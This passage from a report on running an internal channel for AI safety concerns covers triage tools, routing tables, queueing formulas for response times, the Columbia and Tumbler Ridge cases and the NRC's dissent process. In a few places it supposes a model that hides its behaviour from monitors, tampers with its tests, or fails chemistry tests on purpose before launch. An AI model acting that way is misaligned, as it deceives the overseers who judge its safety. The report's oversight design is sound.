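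AI models can now do much of this sorting. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system called AIDA on 1,247 security alerts, about 18 per cent of which were real attacks. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attacks, while the best of five other approaches missed 40.4 per cent. AIDA flagged 18.4 per cent of the alerts, so few of its flags were false alarms. The tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better. AIDA missed all three alerts of one rare type. Three alerts are too few to prove anything, but the misses are a reason for caution because a serious AI case may be the first of its kind.

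In medicine, *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that chose the right level of care in 49 of 50 written scenarios. Five expert nurses were right 94.4 per cent of the time on the same scenarios. A language model without the added design was right on only 42 per cent of them, and on a larger set it rated 44 per cent of cases as more serious than they were. A company that just pastes its cases into a chatbot might therefore get many false alarms.

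*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) compared several designs on 427 messages, 147 of them about emergencies. One design caught 84 per cent of the emergencies, but 41 per cent of its flags were false alarms. Another had a smaller share of false alarms, 35 per cent, but caught only 57 per cent of the emergencies.

The system that went into use in June 2026 uses a language model to pick out the symptoms in a message and a separate set of rules, which clinicians can read and edit, to determine whether they amount to an emergency. This separation makes mistakes easier to fix. When the model took "breathing difficulty" from a mother's hypothetical question about her unborn baby, the engineers knew they had to improve the model's reading, not the rules. An AI company could do the same with its trigger list, so that staff can see why the software flagged a case.

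AI can help with routing too. *Intelligent Triage* describes a system that ran at Azure for more than six months, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and gave the receiving team a reason for each choice. The agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) asks customers questions before it routes them, and its hand-offs exceeded 90 per cent in both precision and recall. Asking questions first could be especially useful on an anonymous line, because software can ask obvious follow-up questions while the raiser is still on the page, instead of waiting several days for them to log back in.

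None of these systems sorted questions about AI risk. Until someone tests software on such questions, a sensible rule is that it can raise a case's priority, suggest a team and draft questions, but only a person can lower the priority or close the case. The company also shouldn't let a model sort reports about itself, since a model that hides its behaviour from monitors might hide a complaint too. With four cases a week, a person can easily read them all.

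### The Columbia requests

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. They couldn't tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

NASA managers received three requests for pictures. The head of the group that analysed launch film asked a shuttle manager on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another NASA manager to ask what it would take to get pictures. The same day, Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. The formal route ran through the mission evaluation room to the mission management team. Rocha's team didn't use it, partly because mission managers had taken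 so little part in the team's work.

The manager who took that call contacted the military the same day, and the shuttle manager did so on the seventh day. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about this and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers she asked knew of no official request, and she never asked the team analysing the damage. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

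Rocha's team took this as a refusal of its own request, although it was partly a response to the earlier one. A manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if they were a "mandatory need", but the engineers couldn't show that need without the pictures. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

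The accident investigation board concluded that managers saw the request for pictures as a "non-critical engineering desire", partly because it had come through the engineering department. The route was only one of several causes. Managers already believed that foam couldn't seriously harm the shuttle, an expert they trusted agreed, and Ham thought nobody could repair the damage anyway. The pictures might also have been unclear. But NASA later found that a second shuttle could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day. The first request came early enough for that, but the manager who received it took five days to call the military.

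Triage of the strike also failed. Staff first classed it as "out-of-family", meaning outside NASA's experience. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers should then have become a "tiger team" with defined responsibilities, but they never did, so no mission manager directed their work. By the seventh day, a safety official had heard that the strike was "in-family", a familiar type of problem, and the safety staff did nothing to obtain pictures.

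A company can guard against this by requiring whoever receives a case to get it to the right place and stay responsible for it until someone there accepts it. Under this rule, the manager who opened Rocha's email would have had to take the request to the mission management team and tell Rocha the outcome. If several people ask for the same thing, the company can link their cases, but it should answer each person separately so that nobody mistakes a reply to someone else for their own.

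### A central desk or local contacts

A company can send every case to one central desk or put a trained contact in each team. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme is a large example of central review. Staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about any planned use of AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the programme received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 received since 2019. Over 30 per cent of them involved AI agents or similar autonomous features.

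Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through a broader review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. This is a good way to sort cases from people who aren't experts, because an engineer can report whether a tool is still running much more reliably than they can judge how dangerous it is.

IBM relies more on local contacts. Trained representatives in its business units, called AI ethics "focal points", are the first people to approach with a concern. They handle what they can and escalate the rest to a central AI Ethics Board, which IBM now appears to call its Responsible Technology Board. IBM and its wholly owned subsidiaries had about 264,300 employees in 2025, according to IBM's *Data and Policies*. There seems to be no public figure for the number of focal points or the number of cases they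 escalate, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

The two companies are more alike than they seem, since Microsoft also has responsible AI "champions" in its product groups. Sensitive Uses mainly reviews plans before release, so its caseload is weak evidence of how many concerns staff would raise about systems already in use.

A local contact knows the system and can often answer in minutes, but may report to the same manager as the team in question. Local contacts see only their own team's cases, so they could miss a pattern across several teams. They also get little practice with serious cases. If ten contacts shared the example company's 200 cases equally, each would see a serious one only once every two years.

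A company of this size should therefore have a central specialist triage cases, with local contacts helping people raise questions and find the right expert. Contacts can answer simple questions themselves, provided they record every one. Requiring people to go through a contact before reaching the specialist would only make them wait longer.

### Conflicts of interest and restricted information

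The people who know most about a problem are often the ones who caused it. The people who built the filter can read its settings faster than anyone, but they may also hope the problem is a harmless logging fault. The specialist should ask them for the facts, but should personally check the settings or a test result and close the case. If the case is about whether the specialist's own earlier decision was right, a deputy should take it.

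Other cases involve information that only a few people are allowed to see, such as an unreleased model's abilities or a method for making a weapon. NASA had a similar problem with the space shuttle Columbia. Nobody in the operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do, and managers dismissed military pictures of the shuttle as unlikely to help without knowing how good they would be.

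A company can prepare for this by listing, for each restricted subject, two people who have access and can judge a case. The case record can show everyone in the channel that a case exists, who has it and when an answer is due, while hiding the contents. The contractor with the chemistry answers should send a link to the secure system that stores them, because pasting them into the form could spread the information the tests are meant to protect.

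### Keeping automated alerts separate

Monitoring software can produce more alerts in a day than staff raise cases in a year, and many of the alerts don't matter. *How Incidental are the Incidents?*, a study of 18 online services at a multinational company, found that many incidents didn't matter even when a large number arrived within a short time. If the example company's monitors sent 50 alerts to the specialist's queue each working day, the four cases from staff would make up under 2 per cent of the week's arrivals.

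The Azure system had a similar imbalance. Customer reports made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the incidents that Pham and colleagues used. These reports were sparse and lacked a regular structure, so the team added a separate model trained only on them. A company should likewise keep a separate queue for cases raised by people. Alerts should go first to whoever runs the system, with repeated alerts about the same fault grouped together. An alert should become a case if it meets a trigger on the company's list or nobody has dealt with it by the end of the next working day.

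### A routing table for the example company

The specialist reads down this table and uses the first row that fits. "Now" means calling someone at once, "today" means a first look the same working day, and "in turn" means the ordinary queue. If the specialist can't decide between two priorities, the higher one applies.

| What the case looks like | Priority | Goes to | Back-up | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
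| Harm is happening, or a model is acting out of bounds | Now | On-call engineer who can switch the system off | Second on-call engineer | Stop the harm first and investigate afterwards |
| Someone accuses a person or the company of a breach | Today | Investigator outside the team | Board member, if executives are involved | Nobody the report accuses may see it; any live hazard also goes to the on-call engineer |
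| A required filter, monitor or log is off or silent | Today | Specialist, who asks the system's owners for the settings | Deputy specialist | The owners supply facts but don't close the case |
| A model gave forbidden help, or tampered with its monitoring or tests | Today | Specialist and the head of safety testing | Deputy specialist | The model concerned takes no part in sorting the case |
| A model skipped or failed a required safety test | Today | Head of safety testing | Specialist | The team releasing the model doesn't close the case |
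| The details are restricted | As for the matching row | Someone on the access list for that subject | Second person on the list | The open record shows only the owner and the due date |
| Someone is worried but can't say exactly why | Today for a first look, then by impact and urgency | Specialist | Deputy specialist | Only a person may lower the priority |
| An ordinary question | In turn | Specialist or a local contact | Deputy specialist | Record the question and the answer |
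| Nothing above fits, or two teams each say it belongs to the other | Today | Specialist, who keeps it until someone accepts it | Deputy specialist | A third change of owner means one conversation with everyone involved |

Any case that might be a reportable incident also goes straight to the person who files reports with the state, because the legal reporting period may have already started.

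## Response times and bottlenecks

The engineer's report about the blank log has reached the specialist, who already has other cases open. The engineer's wait now depends mostly on the specialist's spare capacity. A company can use a short formula to get a rough estimate of the wait and work out how many people its channel needs.

A company should separately time how long it takes to acknowledge a case, take a first protective step, and reach a decision. For the blank log, the acknowledgement is a message telling the engineer which person is handling the case. The protective step might be to limit the assistant to a few users while someone checks the filter. The decision settles what happens to the filter and the assistant.

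If the company protects people on the first day, it can reasonably take three weeks to decide. But if it measures only a single "response time", quick acknowledgements could hide that an unfiltered assistant ran for those three weeks.

### Time limits in use

The European Union (2024) sets time limits for handling internal reports in its Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and the environment. An organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Public authorities have similar limits but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. When many reports arrive at once, member states may let authorities handle reports of serious breaches first, but the feedback deadline still applies to the other reports.

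The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies to place their whistleblowing policies on a six-step scale. The lowest step has no timelines. The next three add, in turn, an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 days and a final outcome within 90 days. At the fifth step, a person who raised a concern may take it to the board or leadership if the company misses a deadline. At the sixth, they may also take it to regulators or other outsiders.

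In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI and xAI chose the lowest step for response times, while a third company, apparently Google DeepMind, chose the highest. By summer 2026 OpenAI had apparently moved up to response times of seven days and 30 days. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies zero for acknowledging reports within seven days. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI ten out of ten and the other eight companies zero. OpenAI's score is generous, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets the seven-day and 30-day times only for misconduct.

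Software companies keep engineers on call, ready to respond to a fault within minutes at any hour of their shift. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Google's *On-Call* also describes problems that can wait for working hours, such as failing backups for a service that hasn't launched.

Google bases its engineers' response times on how much downtime it will accept. A service that may be down for only 0.01 per cent of a three-month period can be down for about 13 minutes. An engineer who took half an hour to respond to a complete outage would miss that target before starting work.

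| Standard | Acknowledgement | First protective step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, internal reports | 7 days | No limit | Feedback within 3 months |
| Future of Life Institute's scale, OpenAI's apparent step | 7 days | No limit | Update within 30 days |
| Future of Life Institute's scale, top three steps | 7 days | No limit | Final outcome within 90 days |
| Google's on-call practice | 5 or 30 minutes for urgent faults | Reduce harm to users before finding a full fix | No general limit |

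Only the on-call practice deals with stopping harm. The Directive and the survey scale are mainly about accusations, where an investigator can often interview a witness next week as easily as today. A company that borrows its time limits from a whistleblowing policy will have no limit for the protective step, which matters most when a system is running without its filter.

### When the model launches tomorrow

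Regular updates keep the person who raised a concern informed, but they don't protect anyone from the risk. Suppose the contractor reports on Wednesday that a new model may be failing its chemistry tests on purpose, and the company plans to launch the model on Thursday. If the company has promised an update within 30 days, it can launch on schedule and still keep its promise by writing to the contractor four weeks later. California's monthly updates have the same weakness.

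Thirty days can be too long to wait for an update even when the launch is some way off. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. If someone raised a concern on the first day of such a test, an update 30 days later could arrive more than a week after the test ended.

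Under *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, some actions need a human's approval first. Designers compare the expected wait for that approval with the time in which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, they must add reviewers, send them fewer requests or forbid that kind of action. When nobody can answer in time, the system treats the request as denied.

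A company can make the same comparison for a launch. It can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so a late answer still does some good, though it won't undo harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the deadline for a useful protective step is just before publication. The specialist should write that deadline on the case record and work backwards from it. In the contractor's case, someone with the authority to postpone the launch has to decide by Wednesday evening.

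### Why waits grow near full capacity

For one specialist who takes cases in order, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

**average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in cases per week, and the result is the average number of weeks from a case's arrival to the end of its review. The example company's specialist can finish five cases a week and receives four, so the average is one week.

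To derive the formula, let T be the average number of weeks a case stays open. If four cases arrive each week, an average of 4T cases are open at any moment. A new case has to wait for all of them and then for its own review, and each review takes a fifth of a week on average. So T = (4T + 1) / 5, which gives T = 1. On average, a new case has four others ahead of it, and the specialist reviews one per working day, so it closes after a week.

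| Arrivals per week | Utilisation | Spare capacity per week | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 3 cases | 0.33 weeks |
| 3 | 60% | 2 cases | 0.5 weeks |
| 4 | 80% | 1 case | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 90% | 0.5 cases | 2 weeks |
| 4.75 | 95% | 0.25 cases | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 100% | None | The backlog never settles |

Raising arrivals from 4 to 4.75 cases a week adds only three cases every four weeks, but it quadruples the average response time. The specialist can't use idle time from a quiet Monday to handle three cases that arrive together on Thursday. Only spare capacity reduces a backlog, and at 4.75 arrivals a week the backlog shrinks by about one case a month.

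Some cases take much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, with four arrivals a week, about 14 per cent of cases, or 27 of the 200 each year, take more than two weeks. The specialist finishes only 18 per cent within a working day of arrival. If the contractor's case simply joined the queue on the day before launch, it would have less than a one in five chance of being answered in time.

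### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the specialist is never away and that nobody withdraws a case because it is taking too long. Real channels break all of these assumptions to some degree, so the results are better for comparing staffing plans than for promising anyone a response date.

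The number of cases can also be a misleading measure of workload, because twenty routine questions may take less work than one dispute about chemistry. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where losses could be high, would cap reviewers' hours rather than the number of submissions they accept. Google similarly limits its engineers to two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because an incident takes about six hours on average, including the follow-up.

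Reviewers may also make more mistakes as the queue gets longer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models people handling cases that an AI system escalates. It assumes that their accuracy stays the same however many cases are waiting, and suggests fatigue as a subject for later research. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, some of those mistakes will come back as new work, and the real wait will be longer than the formula predicts.

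The formula covers only the time a case spends waiting for the specialist or under review. Someone who raises a question anonymously and logs in every three days can add more delay than the queue does, and hiring another specialist won't shorten that delay.

### Bursts before a launch

Questions about a new model are likely to cluster in the weeks before its launch. Kingman's approximation, which the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, allows for uneven arrivals:

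**average wait ≈ (u / (1 − u)) × ((a + s) / 2) × average review time**

Here u is utilisation, and a measures how irregularly cases arrive. It equals the standard deviation of the gaps between cases divided by the average gap, with the result squared. The same calculation on review times gives s. Both equal 1 under the assumptions of the simpler formula. At 80 per cent utilisation, the average wait before a review starts is 4 × 1 × one day, or four working days. The review adds one more day, giving the same one-week total as before.

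Suppose launches make arrivals so uneven that the standard deviation of the gaps between cases is twice the average gap. Then a is 4, and the average wait rises from four working days to ten, although the specialist still receives four cases a week. A company that looked only at its yearly total of cases would not see what caused the delay.

Kingman's approximation gives a long-run average and assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent, so for a single launch it is easier to count the cases directly. If 12 cases arrive on the Monday of launch week instead of the usual four spread over the week, the specialist will close about five by Friday, leaving seven open on launch day. The specialist can handle only one case a week beyond the usual four, so clearing those seven will take another seven weeks. The company knows the launch date months ahead, so it can assign another reviewer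 to help that week and have the cases that bear on the launch reviewed first.

Outside experts can also run short of time. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it had limited capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

A single long case can cause as much delay as a burst of cases. If the specialist spent four weeks only on the contractor's chemistry answers, 16 other cases would pile up, and clearing them would take 16 weeks. Any case that needs more than about three days of the specialist's time should become a separate project with its own reviewer.

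### Returned cases

Some cases come back because the raiser has new evidence or the answer didn't address the question. Suppose one in ten reviews, including repeat reviews, leads to another full review. The specialist then does 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4, reviews a week instead of four. That small increase uses almost half of the spare capacity, and the average time for a case doubles to two weeks. If one in five reviews leads to another, the specialist has to do 4 / 0.8 = 5 reviews a week, which is the whole capacity, so the backlog never stabilizes.

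The average is lower if no case can return more than once, at about 1.8 weeks when one in ten comes back and six weeks when one in five does. Either way, a specialist who rushes the first answer may end up with a longer queue.

Using AI to help a company's specialist may not shorten waits. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that can do each task by hand or check an AI system's attempt at it. In this model, AI help can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen waits, because the same team has to check the output and repair the errors that slip through. It relieves an overloaded team only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand.

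Suppose AI drafts at the example company cut 19 reviews in 20 from an average of one day to half a day. The twentieth draft contains a mistake that takes eight and a half days to fix. The average review time falls to 0.9 days, but the average wait rises from four working days to about five and a half. The company should therefore track how long the worst cases take as well as the average.

### Shared queues, urgent cases and absences

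Suppose a company twice the size receives eight cases a week and employs two specialists. If each specialist has a separate queue that receives four cases a week, a case takes one week on average. If they share one queue and each takes the next case when free, the average falls to about 0.56 weeks, or less than three working days. Separate queues are slower because one specialist can have nothing to do while the other has cases waiting. The gain depends on both specialists being able to handle any case, so a company that divides its cases by subject loses part of the gain. *SARC* uses the Erlang C formula, which extends this calculation to any number of reviewers.

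Taking urgent cases first greatly shortens their wait and only slightly lengthens the wait for others. Suppose one case every two weeks is urgent, which is about what the stricter triage threshold would flag at the example company. If the specialist finishes the current review before turning to an urgent case, the average wait for urgent cases falls from four working days to about 0.9, while the average for routine cases rises from four to about 4.4. If the specialist puts the current review aside at once, the average urgent wait falls to less than an hour of working time.

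This also makes a lower triage threshold more attractive. With 63 flagged cases a year instead of 24, and the specialist still finishing each review before starting the next, flagged cases would wait about 1.1 working days and routine ones about 5.3. But if staff mark every case as urgent, all cases wait four days again. *Flow-by-Flow* warns of a similar problem with its bypass route, where a second queue forms unless the number of users stays below the route's capacity.

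Absences do the most damage because the backlog they create clears slowly. If the specialist takes two weeks off and nobody covers, eight cases are waiting on their return. New cases keep arriving at four a week and the specialist can handle five, so the backlog shrinks by one case a week and takes eight weeks to clear. Six weeks of leave, illness and training in a 50-week year would cut the specialist's yearly capacity from 250 cases to 220 and raise utilisation from 80 to 91 per cent.

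### Whether slow answers put people off

An employee who has heard nothing for three weeks can't tell whether an answer is still coming, so long waits probably discourage some people from using the channel again. The Danish nurses who stopped calling the emergency team after unpleasant encounters offer indirect support, as does the employee who kept quiet after a colleague's complaint achieved nothing. But neither study measured the effect of delay by itself.

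If slow answers do drive people away, average response times could improve simply because fewer people are raising questions. Suppose arrivals fall from 4.75 cases a week to 4 because some staff have given up. The average time drops from four weeks to one, and a manager might credit the specialist, even though staff are no longer reporting about 37 cases a year. A manager who sees waits improve should therefore check whether the number of cases has fallen too.

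### Staffing rules

**Every expert needs a deputy.** Some Google teams, like Azure's, keep a second engineer on call to take any calls the first one misses. Two related teams can also back each other up, which suits a company too small to pay for a separate deputy. Most Google teams expect new hires to take three to nine months before they go on call, so a company needs to choose a deputy well before the specialist goes on holiday.

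Deputies also need practice. Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely do the job become overconfident or lose confidence. If the deputy ran the example company's queue one week in four, they would see about 50 cases a year, but perhaps only one serious one. Rehearsing old incidents, as Google's teams do, could give them more practice with serious cases.

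**The channel needs spare capacity all year.** Eighty per cent utilisation, including absences, is a reasonable upper limit for a single specialist. The unused day each week keeps the average response time at one week instead of four, though managers may see it as waste. If the specialist could finish six cases a week instead of five, the average would halve, and the number of cases taking more than two weeks would fall from 27 a year to about four. Having local contacts answer one simple question a week would do the same.

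**Someone should take temporary precautions while a case waits.** Under Google's guidelines, on-call engineers should first reduce the harm to users, then fix the fault fully. They might restore the previous software version, switch off a feature or redirect traffic from the faulty machines, which can take seconds. For an AI system, the equivalents include restoring the previous model, removing one of the model's tools, limiting access to a few people or postponing a launch by a day.

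The company should agree in advance on actions, such as switching off a tool, that the on-call engineer can take without asking a risk specialist. Google's minimum for round-the-clock cover from one site is eight engineers, with two on call at a time, and a company of 1,000 people can't justify that many risk specialists. It probably has engineers on call already, and they can switch off a tool without understanding why its filter failed.

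Most holds will turn out to be unnecessary delays, because only four of the 24 cases a year that the stricter threshold flags are serious. If all 24 led to a hold and went through the ordinary queue, the holds would total about 120 working days a year across the company's systems. Reviewing these cases next, as soon as the current review ends, would cut the total to about 46. Quick reviews therefore make holds easier for managers to accept.

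A case should move up automatically when its deadline passes. The top two steps of the Future of Life Institute's scale give the raiser a right to escalate after a missed deadline. That is better than nothing, but a possibly frightened person then has to complain a second time. Software can instead pass the case to the next person. Any hold should stay in place until that person decides, for the same reason that *SARC* treats an unanswered request as denied.

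The time limit has to fit the staffing, or escalated cases will pile up with senior managers. At the example company's present capacity, a one-week limit on every case would send about 74 cases a year to a senior manager, who would soon stop reading them. A two-week limit would send 27, or only about four if the company had capacity for six cases a week.

In the European Union, the Directive protects people who tell the press about a breach if they have already reported it to an authority, whether or not they reported it internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the feedback period. They don't have to wait if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

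The following limits would suit the example company once it can handle six cases a week. They are based on the priorities in the routing table. Any legal reporting deadlines also apply.

| Priority | Acknowledgement | First protective step | Decision | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Next working day | Second on-call engineer, then the head of engineering |
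| Today | Same working day | Same working day, or before the launch if that is sooner | 5 working days | Deputy, then the executive responsible for safety |
| In turn | Next working day | None, unless the case becomes more serious | 10 working days | Deputy, then the specialist's manager |

The specialist has to put other work aside when a case with a "today" limit arrives. Five working days won't be enough to find out whether the contractor's model is cheating on its chemistry tests, but by the end of that time the company only has to decide whether the launch stays on hold while the experts keep investigating.

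## Deciding, answering and handling disagreement

Even when a case reaches the right people in time, they can disagree about what to do. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees wanted the company to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The company decided not to, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

A user in British Columbia described violent scenes to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some took the chats as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police. On 10 February 2026 the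 user, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself.

OpenAI said that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" and that the chats did not meet that standard. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says the company's investigators look for warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. Privacy is a serious reason for caution. People write crime fiction and say things in anger that they don't mean, and a company can't take back a report after giving the police someone's name.

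The ban did little, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI has also made voluntary changes to how it handles such cases. It no longer requires a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it will consider a referral, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess cases, and OpenAI has a direct contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company told Canadian ministers that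 it would refer the same chats today.

Accounts differ on who made the decision in June 2025. In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman. They allege that the investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Kwon denies this, saying that the team's head, Chris Lehane, had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that public relations played no role. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

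More evidence may come out. OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). In October it went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

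### Judging the decision without hindsight

Nobody at OpenAI knew in June 2025 about the eight deaths that now make the decision look obviously wrong. Suppose a company's reviewers disagree about 1,000 violent accounts a year, and two of those users will go on to attack someone. If the company refers all 1,000, the police will look into 998 people who were never going to hurt anyone, but if it refers none, it will miss both attackers. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. But the public hears about the attackers and almost never about the other 998, so one terrible case can't show where the threshold for referral should be.

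The attack came eight months after the chats, so the danger may not have been imminent in June. If so, the managers may have applied the rule correctly, and the problem was that it covered only people who were about to act. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the chats today shows that the rule has changed, but it isn't evidence that anyone broke the old one.

We can still ask whether the company decided sensibly, including whether someone with the right expertise made the decision, whether that person wrote down the reasons, and whether anything would make the company look again. OpenAI didn't recognise the user when she came back, so her second account couldn't prompt anyone to reconsider. That would have been a weakness even if she had never hurt anyone.

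### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The people suing OpenAI aren't sure who made the decision. One complaint alleges that it was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman approved it. A note from June 2025 that named the decision-maker and gave a few sentences of reasons would settle much of this. If OpenAI wrote one, the courts may eventually see it.

A company should decide who will rule on each kind of case before any case arrives. At the example company, the specialist could decide any case where the remedy is to follow existing policy, such as switching a required filter back on. The executive responsible for safety should have to approve leaving a safeguard off, or accepting a risk that the specialist advised against, so that it is easier to restore a protection than to go without one.

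Only the chief executive should be able to override the executive who decides a safety case. Other teams can contribute what they know. The communications team may understand how the public would react to a referral, and the legal team knows what privacy law allows, but neither should be able to veto a safety recommendation.

Anyone who departs from a recommendation should have to explain why in a memo. The US Food and Drug Administration's centre for evaluating drugs has this rule, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of how another US agency handles disagreement. The memo should give the recommendation, the name of the person who rejected it, and all the reasons, including commercial ones. Before the decision takes effect, the memo should go to the people who examined the case so that they can correct any factual errors.

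Such a memo could become evidence against the company, which is a real drawback and one that lawyers may raise. But without a memo, the company has to reconstruct its reasons years later from people's memories, while its opponents offer a less favorable account.

The record should also state what would reopen the case, such as new evidence or the failure of an assumption behind the decision. For example, if a company bans a violent user on the assumption that the ban will keep them out, a second account should reopen the case, and someone needs a way to detect that account. If the danger could grow slowly, the record should also set a date to review the decision.

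### Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal process for employees and contractors to file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. The agency's directive (NRC, 2023) sets out the steps and a target time for each in business days.

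| Step | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the case belongs in the process | 10 days |
| Rapid resolution | The submitter and the decision-maker may meet to look for an agreement | 10 days |
| Panel | The agency appoints reviewers, normally three | 10 days |
| Report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 days |
| Decision | A senior manager decides and gives written reasons | 30 days |
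| Appeal | The agency's top manager, or the commissioners, review the decision | 77 days |

The first five steps add up to 135 business days. The whole process, including the 15 days an employee has to file an appeal, can take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks.

The submitter normally must discuss the matter with managers before filing. The written submission describes the agency's position, the submitter's own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. The submitter can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of them. The chair can't be the submitter's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position.

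The panel starts by writing a short summary of the issues and asking the submitter to agree to it. This step is worth copying because it keeps reviewers from spending months on a question the submitter didn't raise. Under the directive, panels must also disregard the submitter's qualifications and motives.

The panel's report doesn't bind the decision-maker, who is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed position and has an obvious interest in defending the office's work. The independent panel makes a good argument harder to dismiss, and an appeal takes the decision out of the office. But contractors can't appeal, so under the same rule, the contractor who suspects a model of failing chemistry tests on purpose would have to accept the first decision.

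The final steps of one 2017 case went quickly. The panel reported on 5 June, the decision followed on 28 June, and the NRC published the documents on 21 July, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. The advocacy group points out that a submitter can nominate only one of the panel's three members, so the submitter's nominees can't form a majority. That seems right for a panel meant to be impartial, provided managers don't fill the other two seats with their own supporters.

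### What NRC staff think of the process

Few employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file differing professional opinions. In a 2025 report, the NRC counted 63 since 2008, fewer than four a year at an agency that had about 2,800 employees in 2020. This could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they're afraid to file.

An earlier survey for the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that employees worried about negative consequences from using the two processes. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of people who had filed opinions said they felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Few people file, so that group is probably small, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to reply. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, another page from the Union of Concerned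 Scientists, an advocacy group, says that only 15 per cent of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern this way.

A larger survey had milder results. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), 2,132 employees replied, or 76 per cent of those invited. The differing views processes were one of four topics, out of 13, without a majority of favourable answers. Staff who weren't supervisors answered significantly less favourably. But "don't know" answers counted as neither favourable nor unfavourable, and most respondents had probably never used the processes. The result is therefore better evidence that staff lack confidence in the processes than that they have had bad experiences with them.

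Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews. People who had filed opinions mostly doubted that the process reached the right answer, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about how long it took. Both groups could be right, and a company that only speeds up its reviews will not resolve the filers' doubts about the answers.

### Faster reviews and the end of appeals

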